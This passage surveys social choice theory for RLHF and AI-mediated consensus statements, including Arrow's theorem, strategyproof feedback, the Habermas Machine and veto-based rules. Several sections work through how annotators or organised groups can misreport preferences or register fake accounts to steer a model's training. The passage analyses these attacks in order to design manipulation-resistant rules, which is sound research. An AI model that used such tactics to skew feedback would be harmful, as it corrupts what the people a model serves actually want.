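Either way, a smaller set is decisive, so repeating step 2 leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar impossibility theorem applies to rules that return one winner or a set of acceptable alternatives instead of a full ranking.

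### The case against universal alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. If annotators rank responses and a developer wants to treat them democratically, no voting rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. Two developers with the same annotators could therefore choose different rules and end up with different models. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model.

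Mishra's second argument uses a theorem of Amartya Sen's. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism gives each of at least two people the final say over one pair of alternatives that differ only in something private to that person. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both this condition and unanimity if people may hold any preferences. Mishra illustrates the conflict with three statements about a political party, but the rankings in that example produce no contradiction, whereas an adaptation of Sen's original case does.

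Suppose a developer can turn on crude humour for Ann, for Bob or for nobody. Ann would most like nobody to get it, then herself, then Bob. Bob would most like Ann to get it, then himself, then nobody. If each has the right to decide about their own replies, "nobody" must rank above "Ann" and "Bob" above "nobody". But both prefer "Ann" to "Bob", so if that shared preference also counts, every option ranks below another.

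The contradiction depends on nosy preferences, since Ann and Bob each care about what the other reads. A developer who lets users control their own settings would turn the jokes on for Bob only. This violates unanimity because both users prefer "Ann", but few people would object to ignoring that kind of agreement.

Mishra concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that developers should align models to narrower groups. The theorems prove only that every rule fails for some combination of preferences. They don't show whether a rule fails for the people a developer consults, or how badly. Arrow's theorem would also still apply to a narrower group, because it holds for any group of two or more. The case for publishing the voting rule is stronger and doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

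### Ways around the theorem

| Way out | Methods that use it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Drop independence | Ordinary RLHF, Copeland and Kemeny rules | Adding an answer can reverse two others |
| Use utilities instead of rankings | Nash welfare, MaxMin-RLHF | Needs strengths of preference that comparisons reveal poorly, and a way to compare them between people |
| Restrict the preferences people may hold | Linear social choice | The guarantees lapse for views that the features can't express |
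| Choose by lottery | Maximal lotteries | Two users may get conflicting answers |

Whether dropping independence is acceptable depends on the case. It is reasonable to count B's unanimous win over C in B's favour, but not to count seven rewordings of A in A's favour.

Restricting preferences works best when people disagree along one dimension. If three people want answers of about 100, 200 and 400 words and each prefers whatever is closest to their ideal, majority preferences never form a cycle and 200 words wins. If they also disagree about frankness, cycles become possible. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, by Le Breton and Weymark, surveys the literature on which restrictions make Arrow's conditions compatible. Linear social choice may restrict preferences very little. If each of three responses has a feature of its own, weighted sums of the features can produce every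 possible ranking.

### Deciding from a sample of people and issues

Arrow's rule takes everyone's ranking of all the alternatives as input, but a developer has only some people's judgments on some prompts. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this case using randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, such as a prompt with its possible responses. From these pairs, a rule must pick one policy from a limited set of candidates, such as the behaviours that a language model can learn.

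If each issue has only two outcomes, the rule can pick the policy that agrees with the most sampled judgments. With enough samples, this policy agrees with the whole population almost as often as the best candidate does. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the candidates' VC dimension, which is the largest number of yes/no issues that they can settle in every possible combination. Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the number of samples. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because when the issues are pairs of responses and the candidates are rankings, Qiu's rule is the Kemeny rule, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

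With three or more outcomes per issue, the impossibility result holds again. Qiu restates Arrow's conditions so that they only have to hold with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as the sample grows, and adds a condition that the rule must settle on one order for any two outcomes unless the population is evenly split. No rule meets these conditions if every combination of rankings is a permitted policy. Non-dictatorship doesn't need to be stated separately, because a rule based on anonymous samples can't single anyone out.

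A real model can't adopt every combination of answers, since its answers to similar prompts change together. Qiu works out when such limits avoid the impossibility, using the example of a jury that must not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. For the $5,000 burglary, the jury can always move a milder sentence ahead of a harsher one in its recommendations, but not always the reverse. In an unrelated fraud case, it can swap any two sentences. The impossibility holds if the swaps that are always allowed on a single issue form a cycle through three or more outcomes, as they do in the fraud case. It therefore holds for a language model that can rank three responses to one prompt in any order without affecting its other answers. When there is no such cycle, a rule that meets the conditions exists for some sets of candidates, but Qiu leaves open whether one exists for all of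 them.

### Why honesty doesn't always pay

Borda knew that voters could exploit his method. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah quote him as replying, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

Suppose five annotators judge four answers. Three rank them A-B-C-D and two rank them B-A-C-D. Under the Borda count, A gets 13 points and B gets 12. If one of the two who prefer B falsely submits B-C-D-A to put A last, A falls to 11 points and B wins. If the annotators compare every pair instead, the same annotator can make the fitted reward model rank B first with two false labels out of 30, by picking C and D over A.

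Copeland's rule would still elect A, which beats B by 3 to 2 whatever this annotator claims about C and D. An and Du recommend rules that elect the Condorcet winner partly because such rules are harder to manipulate. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule always returns a single winner without using chance, and at least three alternatives can win, then either somebody can sometimes gain by lying or one person dictates the result.

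The proof starts by supposing that one voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from a to b. If no voter can gain by lying, the old ballot must rank a above b, because otherwise a voter whose true preferences matched it would gain by submitting the new one. By the same reasoning, the new ballot must rank b above a. The winner can therefore be replaced only by an alternative that some voter has moved above it. One can then build a group ranking by moving each pair of alternatives to the top of every ballot and ranking the one that wins above the other. This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so it has a dictator, and the same person dictates the winner under the original rule.

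Letting a voting rule use chance helps only a little in preventing strategic voting. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that if people can hold any preferences, every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a mixture of rules that each depend on one person's ballot and rules that each choose between a fixed pair of alternatives.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences when comparing responses. Each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. In one example, response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature and the second annotator only about the second. If both are honest, a has the higher total utility, 1 against ¾. If the first annotator answers as if they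 disliked the second feature, a's apparent total drops to ½ and b is chosen. This raises the first annotator's utility from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second's from ½ to 0. The same lie can also succeed under MaxMin-RLHF.

The loss can be almost total under the method of Zhong and colleagues, which fits a separate reward function for each party. In an example with ten annotators, nine give accuracy a weight of 1, the tenth cares only about mentions of a certain brand, and nobody cares about bullet points.

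| | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Bullet points | True total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

If the tenth annotator claims a weight of 9 on bullet points, b appears to be worth 90.9 and wins. The attack works because the method lets one person report a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. A cap on reported strength would limit the damage, but it would also understate the preferences of people who do care that much.

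Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's results to prove that, with k annotators, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite answer worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one compromise answer at 0.99. The compromise is worth 99 in total, while any one person's favourite is worth about 1.

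### Taking the median

To do better, they restrict the problem. Their learner, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits each annotator's weights separately by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses a policy, treating uncertain estimates as cautiously as Zhong and colleagues' method does.

Taking the median of people's weights limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people weight a feature at 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the last person claims 100. The guarantee that people can't gain by exaggerating assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

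When features trade off against each other, annotators can again gain by lying. For example, three annotators might judge the same answers a and b with weights (1, 0.3), (0.4, 0.9) and (2, 0.6). The medians are (1, 0.6), which favour a, although the first annotator prefers b. If that annotator claims a weight of 5 on the first feature, the median for that feature rises to 2 and b wins.

Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because noisy choices can give an estimated weight the wrong sign. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons per annotator. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the lost welfare by two terms, which grow with √(d/k) and k√(d/n) for k annotators. Ignoring constants, with 10 features and 100 annotators, each annotator would need to make ten million comparisons to bring the second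 term down to 0.1.

The first term relies on the median approaching the average as more annotators join. This happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. If 70% of people weight a feature at −0.1 and 30% weight it at 1, the average is 0.23, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part. The method then minimizes a feature that it should maximize. This harms minorities with strong preferences, whom ballots also serve poorly.

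### Impact space

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine people's preferences when those preferences are already known. In their model, each query offers two responses, and each person's utility is again a weighted sum of features. They summarize a trained model by one vector, its impact. For each query, they multiply the difference between the two responses' features by the model's probability of choosing the first response, minus one half. The impact is the average of these products over all queries.

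Suppose two queries are equally common. For one, the first response is 4 units more detailed than the second, and the model chooses it 90% of the time. For the other, the first response is 4 units warmer, and the model chooses it 60% of the time. Compared with a model that flips coins, the impact is ½ × 4 × 0.4 = 0.8 for detail and ½ × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2 for warmth. Someone with weights of 1 on detail and −2 on warmth gets a welfare of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Welfare is linear in the vector of impacts, and the achievable vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so maximizing total welfare is a standard optimization problem.

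This structure also makes some rules strategyproof. If people vote on each query separately, and the probability of a response never falls when it gains a vote, then an honest vote is always best. This is because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on a query affects only that query's term. This is compatible with the 1/k bound because each query has only two possible results. That restriction is also the theorem's main limit, since a chatbot chooses among countless responses.

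A random dictatorship, which follows a randomly drawn person on each query, is one of these rules. Lying never helps, because a person's answer matters only if they are drawn, and then they want the system to follow their real preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one fixed model can give each person the expected welfare they would get from the random draw, or come as close to it as a developer likes.

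Ordinary RLHF is close to a random dictatorship in this setting. If the model meets the same mix of queries in use as in training and chooses answers with the fitted probabilities, everyone's welfare is the same as if the model copied a randomly drawn annotator each time. Perfectly consistent annotators then have no reason to lie. Annotators who sometimes make mistakes gain by answering as if they cared more, which in practice may only mean choosing more carefully. The Borda lie instead works when strong training makes the model give the top-scoring answer almost every time.

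### Limits on harm, and four datasets

A random dictatorship ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, and its welfare loss has no upper limit. A developer can instead maximize total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a floor. This gives the same solution as maximizing a weighted total in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight.

Floors have drawbacks too. On a single query, a floor at the coin-flip level lets one dissenter force a coin flip on everybody else, although when there are many queries, the model can compensate that person on others. Floors also give people a reason to lie. Suppose one person disagrees with a large majority on one query and agrees with it on another, with equal stakes. The person's gain on one query offsets their loss on the other, so the model can follow the majority on both. If the person claims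 to care only a tenth as much about the query they agree on, the model follows the majority on the disputed one only 55% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual weights from four sets of real choices and calculated what each rule would do, without training a language model. The table shows the share of the best possible total welfare that a random dictatorship loses. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a query, so 0.66 means an average split of 83 to 17. Accuracy is how often the estimated weights correctly predicted choices that were not used to estimate them.

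| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are far below the worst case, but large for a protection that may not be needed. They are higher where people are more divided. For trolley problems, the estimated weights barely predict people's choices, so some of the apparent division is probably noise. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof and would never side with the smaller group, but the comparison did not include it.

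On language-model responses judged by 2,387 annotators, the welfare-maximizing model, RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin flips would have. Setting a welfare floor for each person removed these cases but lowered average welfare, mostly because a small number of people had floors that were hard to meet.

### Who would manipulate a model

Paid annotators have little reason to misreport their preferences to influence a model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI hired people to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff for applicants. An annotator hired this way earns nothing by steering the model and may lose the work for trying. Annotators therefore have an incentive to guess what the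 researchers want, which discourages manipulation but also screens out sincere disagreement.

Payment can create similar pressure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists payment schemes designed to elicit truthful answers, including output agreement, which pays annotators when their answers match another annotator's. An annotator who knows they hold a minority view would earn more by hiding it.

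Careless answers are probably a bigger everyday problem than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without a settled opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority judgment of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Feedback from ordinary users is easier to manipulate, because developers don't vet users and users care how the product behaves. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing each user responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's responses. This catches random clicking, but a strategic user can pass by answering honestly on everything except the one topic they want to influence.

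Organised groups with a stake in what a model tells millions of people have the most reason to manipulate its feedback. They include companies that want recommendations, political campaigns, and lobbies that take part in public consultations. Pooled training limits their influence to roughly their share of the labels. Methods that protect small groups give manipulators more to gain. Under MaxMin-RLHF, for example, a few hundred accounts that pretend to be a badly served minority could steer the whole model. Strategyproof rules remove the reason for one person to lie about their preferences, but a group that registers every member twice still doubles its chance of being drawn in a random dictatorship.

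## Writing one statement that a divided group can accept

Feedback can only favour some existing answers over others. If part of a group can't accept one answer and the rest can't accept another, the group needs a new one. A language model can read everyone's opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit, and draft statements that no member would have written alone. A rule then has to pick one of the drafts. Researchers began with a welfare function in 2022 and have since tried a simulated election, a word-by-word search and a system of vetoes.

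### Drafts ranked by predicted approval

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe building the first system at the AI company DeepMind. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, sorted them into 746 groups and asked them about public policy.

1. Each of the four or five members of a group writes a short opinion.
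2. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
3. A reward model predicts how strongly each member would agree with each draft. Its input includes that member's written opinion, so it can give the same draft different scores for different people.
4. A welfare function combines the predicted scores, and the group sees the draft with the highest welfare.
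5. Members rate the statement from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and trained the reward model on the agreement ratings. The main version used the utilitarian function. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred its statements to those that Chinchilla wrote from a prompt without fine-tuning. Its advantage over the fine-tuned model without steps 3 and 4 was much smaller, though statistically significant, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning rather than the welfare function.

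Members also rated one another's opinions, and 65% of the time they preferred their favourite draft to their favourite opinion, although the people who wrote the opinions weren't trying to please the group. Members started on opposite sides of about half the questions. In 41% of those cases, at least one draft got some agreement from everyone.

A statement could score well just by being sensible and vague. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. On the seven-point scale, these members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did, but they rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular opinions the model was given. The gap is modest, however, so much of a statement's appeal seems to extend to people whose views the model never read.

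Switching from the utilitarian function to Nash or egalitarian welfare made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating. The three functions may often have picked similar drafts, because all 16 came from one model that was given all the opinions.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the successor in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five, who spent about 15 minutes on each question.

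1. Members privately write their opinions, which average 65 words.
2. A fine-tuned Chinchilla drafts 16 statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several finalists.
5. Members rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's winner.
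6. Members privately criticize that winner, and the system uses their critiques to produce revised finalists in the same way.
7. Members rank the revised finalists, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The new system replaced the welfare function with a ranking-based vote. A later essay by some of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains why. A welfare function assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, so people might gain influence by exaggerating theirs.

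### How the Schulze method works

The earlier example of twelve people shows how the method handles circular majorities. In that group, a beats b by 7 votes to 5, b beats c by 8 to 4, and c beats a by 9 to 3.

The Schulze method compares two alternatives through chains of victories. Although b loses to a directly, b beats c and c beats a, so a chain leads from b to a. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, here the 8 votes for b over c. The method finds the strongest chain in each direction and ranks the alternative with the stronger chain higher.

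| Pair | Strongest chain from the first to the second | Strongest chain back | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a beats b: 7 | b beats c, c beats a: 8 | b |
| b and c | b beats c: 8 | c beats a, a beats b: 7 | b |
| c and a | c beats a: 9 | a beats b, b beats c: 7 | c |

The winner is b. When three alternatives form a cycle, the method in effect drops the narrowest majority, which here is the 7 to 5 majority for a over b.

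If there is a Condorcet winner, the Schulze method always elects it, because a chain of victories leading back to it would have to end in a victory over it, and nothing beats a Condorcet winner. Among the nine people who split five to four over A and B, the method elects A. Nasipuri and colleagues' results suggest that at most about 8% of the Habermas Machine's elections contained a cycle, so in most of them the method picked the Condorcet winner.

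Tessler and colleagues chose the method because it satisfies independence of clones. If the model writes a second version of c that everyone ranks next to the first, both versions have the same results against a and b, and the strongest chains between a and b don't change. Several wordings of one draft therefore can't split its vote.

### Comparison with human mediators

For this test, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

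The mediators were not professionals, and this test had no critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, and length raised people's ratings. Members still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in how fairly they summarized the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

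In three other sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether people favoured the revision just because they had put effort into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements took them into account. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

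### Division and minority views

The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of group members on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine. One person changing sides in a group of five typically moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

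Reading other people's opinions did not produce this change, since agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members rated one another's opinions without mediation. Human mediation may work as well as the machine, though, since opinions converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The surveys took place immediately before and after the session, so they don't show how long the change lasted.

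People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

To measure how much minority opinions influenced the statements, Tessler and colleagues turned each text into an embedding and scored its position on a line running from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree". They then found the mixture of majority and minority opinions that best matched the statement's position. If the majority's opinions averaged +1 and the minority's −1, a statement at +0.42 would imply a minority weight of 0.29.

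The minority made up 29% of members on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which would be +0.28 on the same line. The critiques therefore gave the minority somewhat more influence than its share of members. But the position scores are rough and explain only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. The weights are also averages, so they don't guarantee anything to the minority in any one group.

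### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together a representative group of ordinary people to discuss a public issue. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organizes such assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people for an online version that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and used the Habermas Machine on nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

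Agreement within groups rose here too. On five of the nine questions, opinion across the whole assembly also shifted in one direction. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts, towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

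Every group used the machine, so the assembly can't show whether discussion without it would have had the same effect. The researchers tested whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements favoured it more than the group's own opinions did, and found no statistically significant relationship. This test can detect statements that lean towards one side's position, but not statements that argue for one side more persuasively.

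### Choosing each word-piece jointly

The Habermas Machine applies its voting rule only to finished drafts. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) treat the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) as a joint decision. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The probability this model gives to each possible next token stands for how much the person wants it.

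The first of their two targets is a lottery over complete statements that lies in the core, which means that no group could do better by using only its own share of the probability. Suppose seven of ten people value only one statement and the other three value only another. If the lottery always picks the first statement, the three get nothing, but they could get something with their 30% of the probability. If it picks the first statement 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, neither group could do better with its own share.

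Maximizing Nash welfare always produces a lottery in the core. Write uᵢ(p) for person i's expected utility under a lottery p. If p* has the highest possible product of utilities, a small shift towards any other lottery p′ cannot raise that product, which implies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i(p')}{u_i(p^*)}\le 1.$$

Suppose a group of s people could do better by using its share s/n on p′. Each member's ratio in this formula would then be at least n/s, and at least one would be higher. The group's ratios alone would add up to more than n, so the average would exceed 1, which is impossible.

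The lottery also determines how to write the statement one token at a time. If statements beginning "We support" have 30% of the probability and those beginning "We support higher" have 12%, the model writes "higher" after "We support" with probability 0.12/0.30, or 40%. But finding the lottery requires listing every statement it could include, and two options for each of 50 tokens give more than a thousand trillion statements. Blair and Larson tested the lottery on artificial sets of 81 sequences and confirmed that no group could improve on it. Considering only some of the possible statements makes the calculation manageable, and the lottery is still in the core for that restricted set, but Blair and Larson prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large.

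The second target is a single statement chosen by the egalitarian rule. The method scores each statement by the lowest probability that any person's model gives it, and looks for the statement with the highest score. Blair and Larson's best method, beam search, keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step. They compared methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and measured perplexity for the worst-served person. A perplexity of 2.87 means that this person's model gave each token a probability of about 35% on average, and 15.69 corresponds to about 6%.

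| Method | Perplexity for the worst-served person (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Statement from the original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The comparison favours the new methods because they searched for statements with low perplexity under the same models that then scored the results, while the original machine's statements came from a different model. No human rated any of the statements.

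A more basic problem is that people can approve of a sentence they would never have written. In a check on 42 people's opinions about abortion, the probability that a person's model gave to a statement rose with that person's rating of it, but Blair and Larson call the correlation "somewhat low". Another weakness is that, under the egalitarian rule, someone whose model gives low probabilities to almost everything will control the search, much as a badly served group can control MaxMin-RLHF.

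### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

The Schulze method lets five of the nine people impose A on the four who rank it last. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (March 2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a rule for finding common ground should not allow this. They use the proportional veto core, introduced by Hervé Moulin in 1981, which gives every group the power to veto a share of the alternatives equal to its share of the people.

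A group T of the n people can block a statement if they all prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon.$$

Here μ(S) is the share of the drafting model's output that falls in S, and ε is a tolerance that makes blocking harder. When ε is 0, a group of 30% can block only if μ(S) is more than 70%. A statement is in the core if no group can block it.

Suppose the model writes A, B and C equally often for the nine people. The four who rank A last are 44% of the group, so they can block A if they prefer more than 56% of the output to it. They prefer B and C, which make up 67%, so they can block A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the whole group can block C. Only A's five supporters prefer A to B, and they can't block B because A is 33% of the output and they need more than 44%. The core therefore contains only B.

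The result depends on how often the model writes each answer. The four can veto four ninths of the output. If A makes up less than that, they can veto every A, and B is the common ground. If A makes up more, B's opponents can block B, and the core contains only A. The Borda count also depends on these frequencies, so someone who controls the drafting model can change its result too.

Chooi and colleagues defend this dependence with the example of a model that writes a neutral summary 99 times in 100 and an insult to a minority once. Any group of more than 1% can block the insult. Under the Schulze method, the insult wins however many neutral drafts there are, if people regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a bare majority slightly prefers the insult. The case for independence of clones therefore depends on whether a draft's frequency carries information. It does if the model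 drafts statements on behalf of randomly chosen people, but not if it tends to reword the same answer. Chooi and colleagues accept that people would have to find the distribution of drafts broadly acceptable.

### Finding a statement that nobody can block

The number of possible statements is practically infinite and the population may be large, so the algorithm works from samples.

1. Draw a fixed number of statements from the drafting model.
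2. Pick a person at random, ask for their least favourite of the remaining statements and remove it.
3. Repeat step 2 with a new random draw each time until one statement is left.

No group can block the final statement within the sample, because everyone who removed a statement preferred the final one to it. So if all members of a group prefer every statement in some set to the final one, that set contains none of the statements they removed. The members of a group with a share t of the vetoes can therefore all prefer at most a share 1 − t of the statements to the final one, which is too few to block it. Chooi and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough sample, the final statement is in the core for the whole population and all possible drafts, up to the tolerance ε.

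The sample size grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many vetoes. People who can only compare two statements at a time would have to make about 58 million comparisons, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the answers.

Producing a suitable statement takes far fewer drafts than identifying one. The core always contains at least a share ε of the model's output, where ε is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, 30 drafts therefore have at least a 95% chance of including a statement from the core, and the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts would have at least an 81% chance.

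No algorithm can identify a member with substantially fewer samples in every case. Suppose a population splits evenly over two statements, the only ones the model ever writes. Each half can veto half the output, so the statement the model writes less often is vetoed. If the model writes one statement 51% of the time and the other 49%, an algorithm needs thousands of samples to tell reliably which is less common. Halving the gap between the two frequencies quadruples the number of samples needed. Similarly, if the population is almost evenly split, an algorithm must ask people many questions to find out which statement has more support.

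### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, play 100 people with varied backgrounds. For each person, the model wrote one statement on a political topic and ranked all 100 statements from that person's point of view. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. They then measured the smallest tolerance at which the winner was in the core for all 100, so 0 is the best score.

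On abortion, a rule based on vetoes averaged 0.0008, where lower is better. The Borda count averaged 0.0075, the Schulze method 0.0108 and plurality 0.0865, which was worse than a random statement at 0.0609. The four rules ranked in the same order on the other five topics. The veto rule did well with far smaller samples than the theory requires. But a score of 0.0108 means the strongest objection to the Schulze winner exceeded the limit by only about one percentage point, so the case for replacing the Schulze method depends more on its lack of a guarantee than on these results.

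The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement directly, without a vote. This worked for the mixed population but failed when all the simulated voters were conservative.

| Method, on abortion | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule on 20 statements and 20 people | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model also reads the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
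| Model also sees how the 20 people ranked them | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model reads descriptions of the 20 people instead | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

For the conservatives, three of the four versions did worse than a random statement. Chooi and colleagues had predicted this because developers train models to suit the general population. The pattern was weaker on other topics, and real voters may differ from simulated ones, but the result supports keeping an explicit vote even if a model can write a good compromise alone.

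### Whether agreement is the right goal

Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its purpose as well as its voting rule. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He holds that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, and that a process that avoids them loses what matters most. He also points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* draws on Habermas's own theory to question the nature of machine-generated agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes one of these doubts, that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus.

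Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in a January 2026 essay, first presented at a workshop in April 2025. They say that the machine looks for common ground, meaning propositions that people accept for the sake of discussion without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and it would be material for further discussion rather than a binding decision. They accept that online mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, and consider it an open question whether a good proposal needs them.

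This reply describes a more modest use than the critics had in mind, but the system is still trained to produce statements that people endorse. A statement that records a disagreement is chosen only if people prefer it to one that glosses over the disagreement. The essay itself warns that optimizing for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements.

Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence of this. On the site, AI agents write and rank statements for absent users, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Two language models judged its statements more representative than those from nine other methods, but rated them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how concretely they proposed action. Statements from a single prompt asking a model to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but one of the judges found them far less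 representative.

### Values in the design

Zaghouani also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the objective and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The method's history supports this, since each new rule protects different people. The Schulze method favors majorities, the egalitarian search favors the person who is hardest to please, and the veto core protects groups in proportion to their size. The essay treats the choice of rule as an advantage because it is explicit and designers could change it to strengthen minority views. The drafting model is harder to inspect, and the essay acknowledges that the Habermas Machine did nothing to make its drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact repeats.

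Plans for larger groups involve further choices of this kind. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level. But if a majority decided each time, 216 of the 1,000 people could control the outcome, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A minority of 30% spread evenly across the tables might not influence any statement.

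### Predicted votes

In the Habermas Machine experiments, a reward model predicted participants' votes to select the finalists, and participants then voted on those. With four finalists, each the winner among 16 drafts, the predicted votes eliminated 60 of the 64 drafts. If the reward model mispredicts someone's preferences, that person may never see the draft they would have preferred. The essay notes that such models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. It recommends asking people for more detail when the model is uncertain and showing them their predicted votes so they can correct mistakes.

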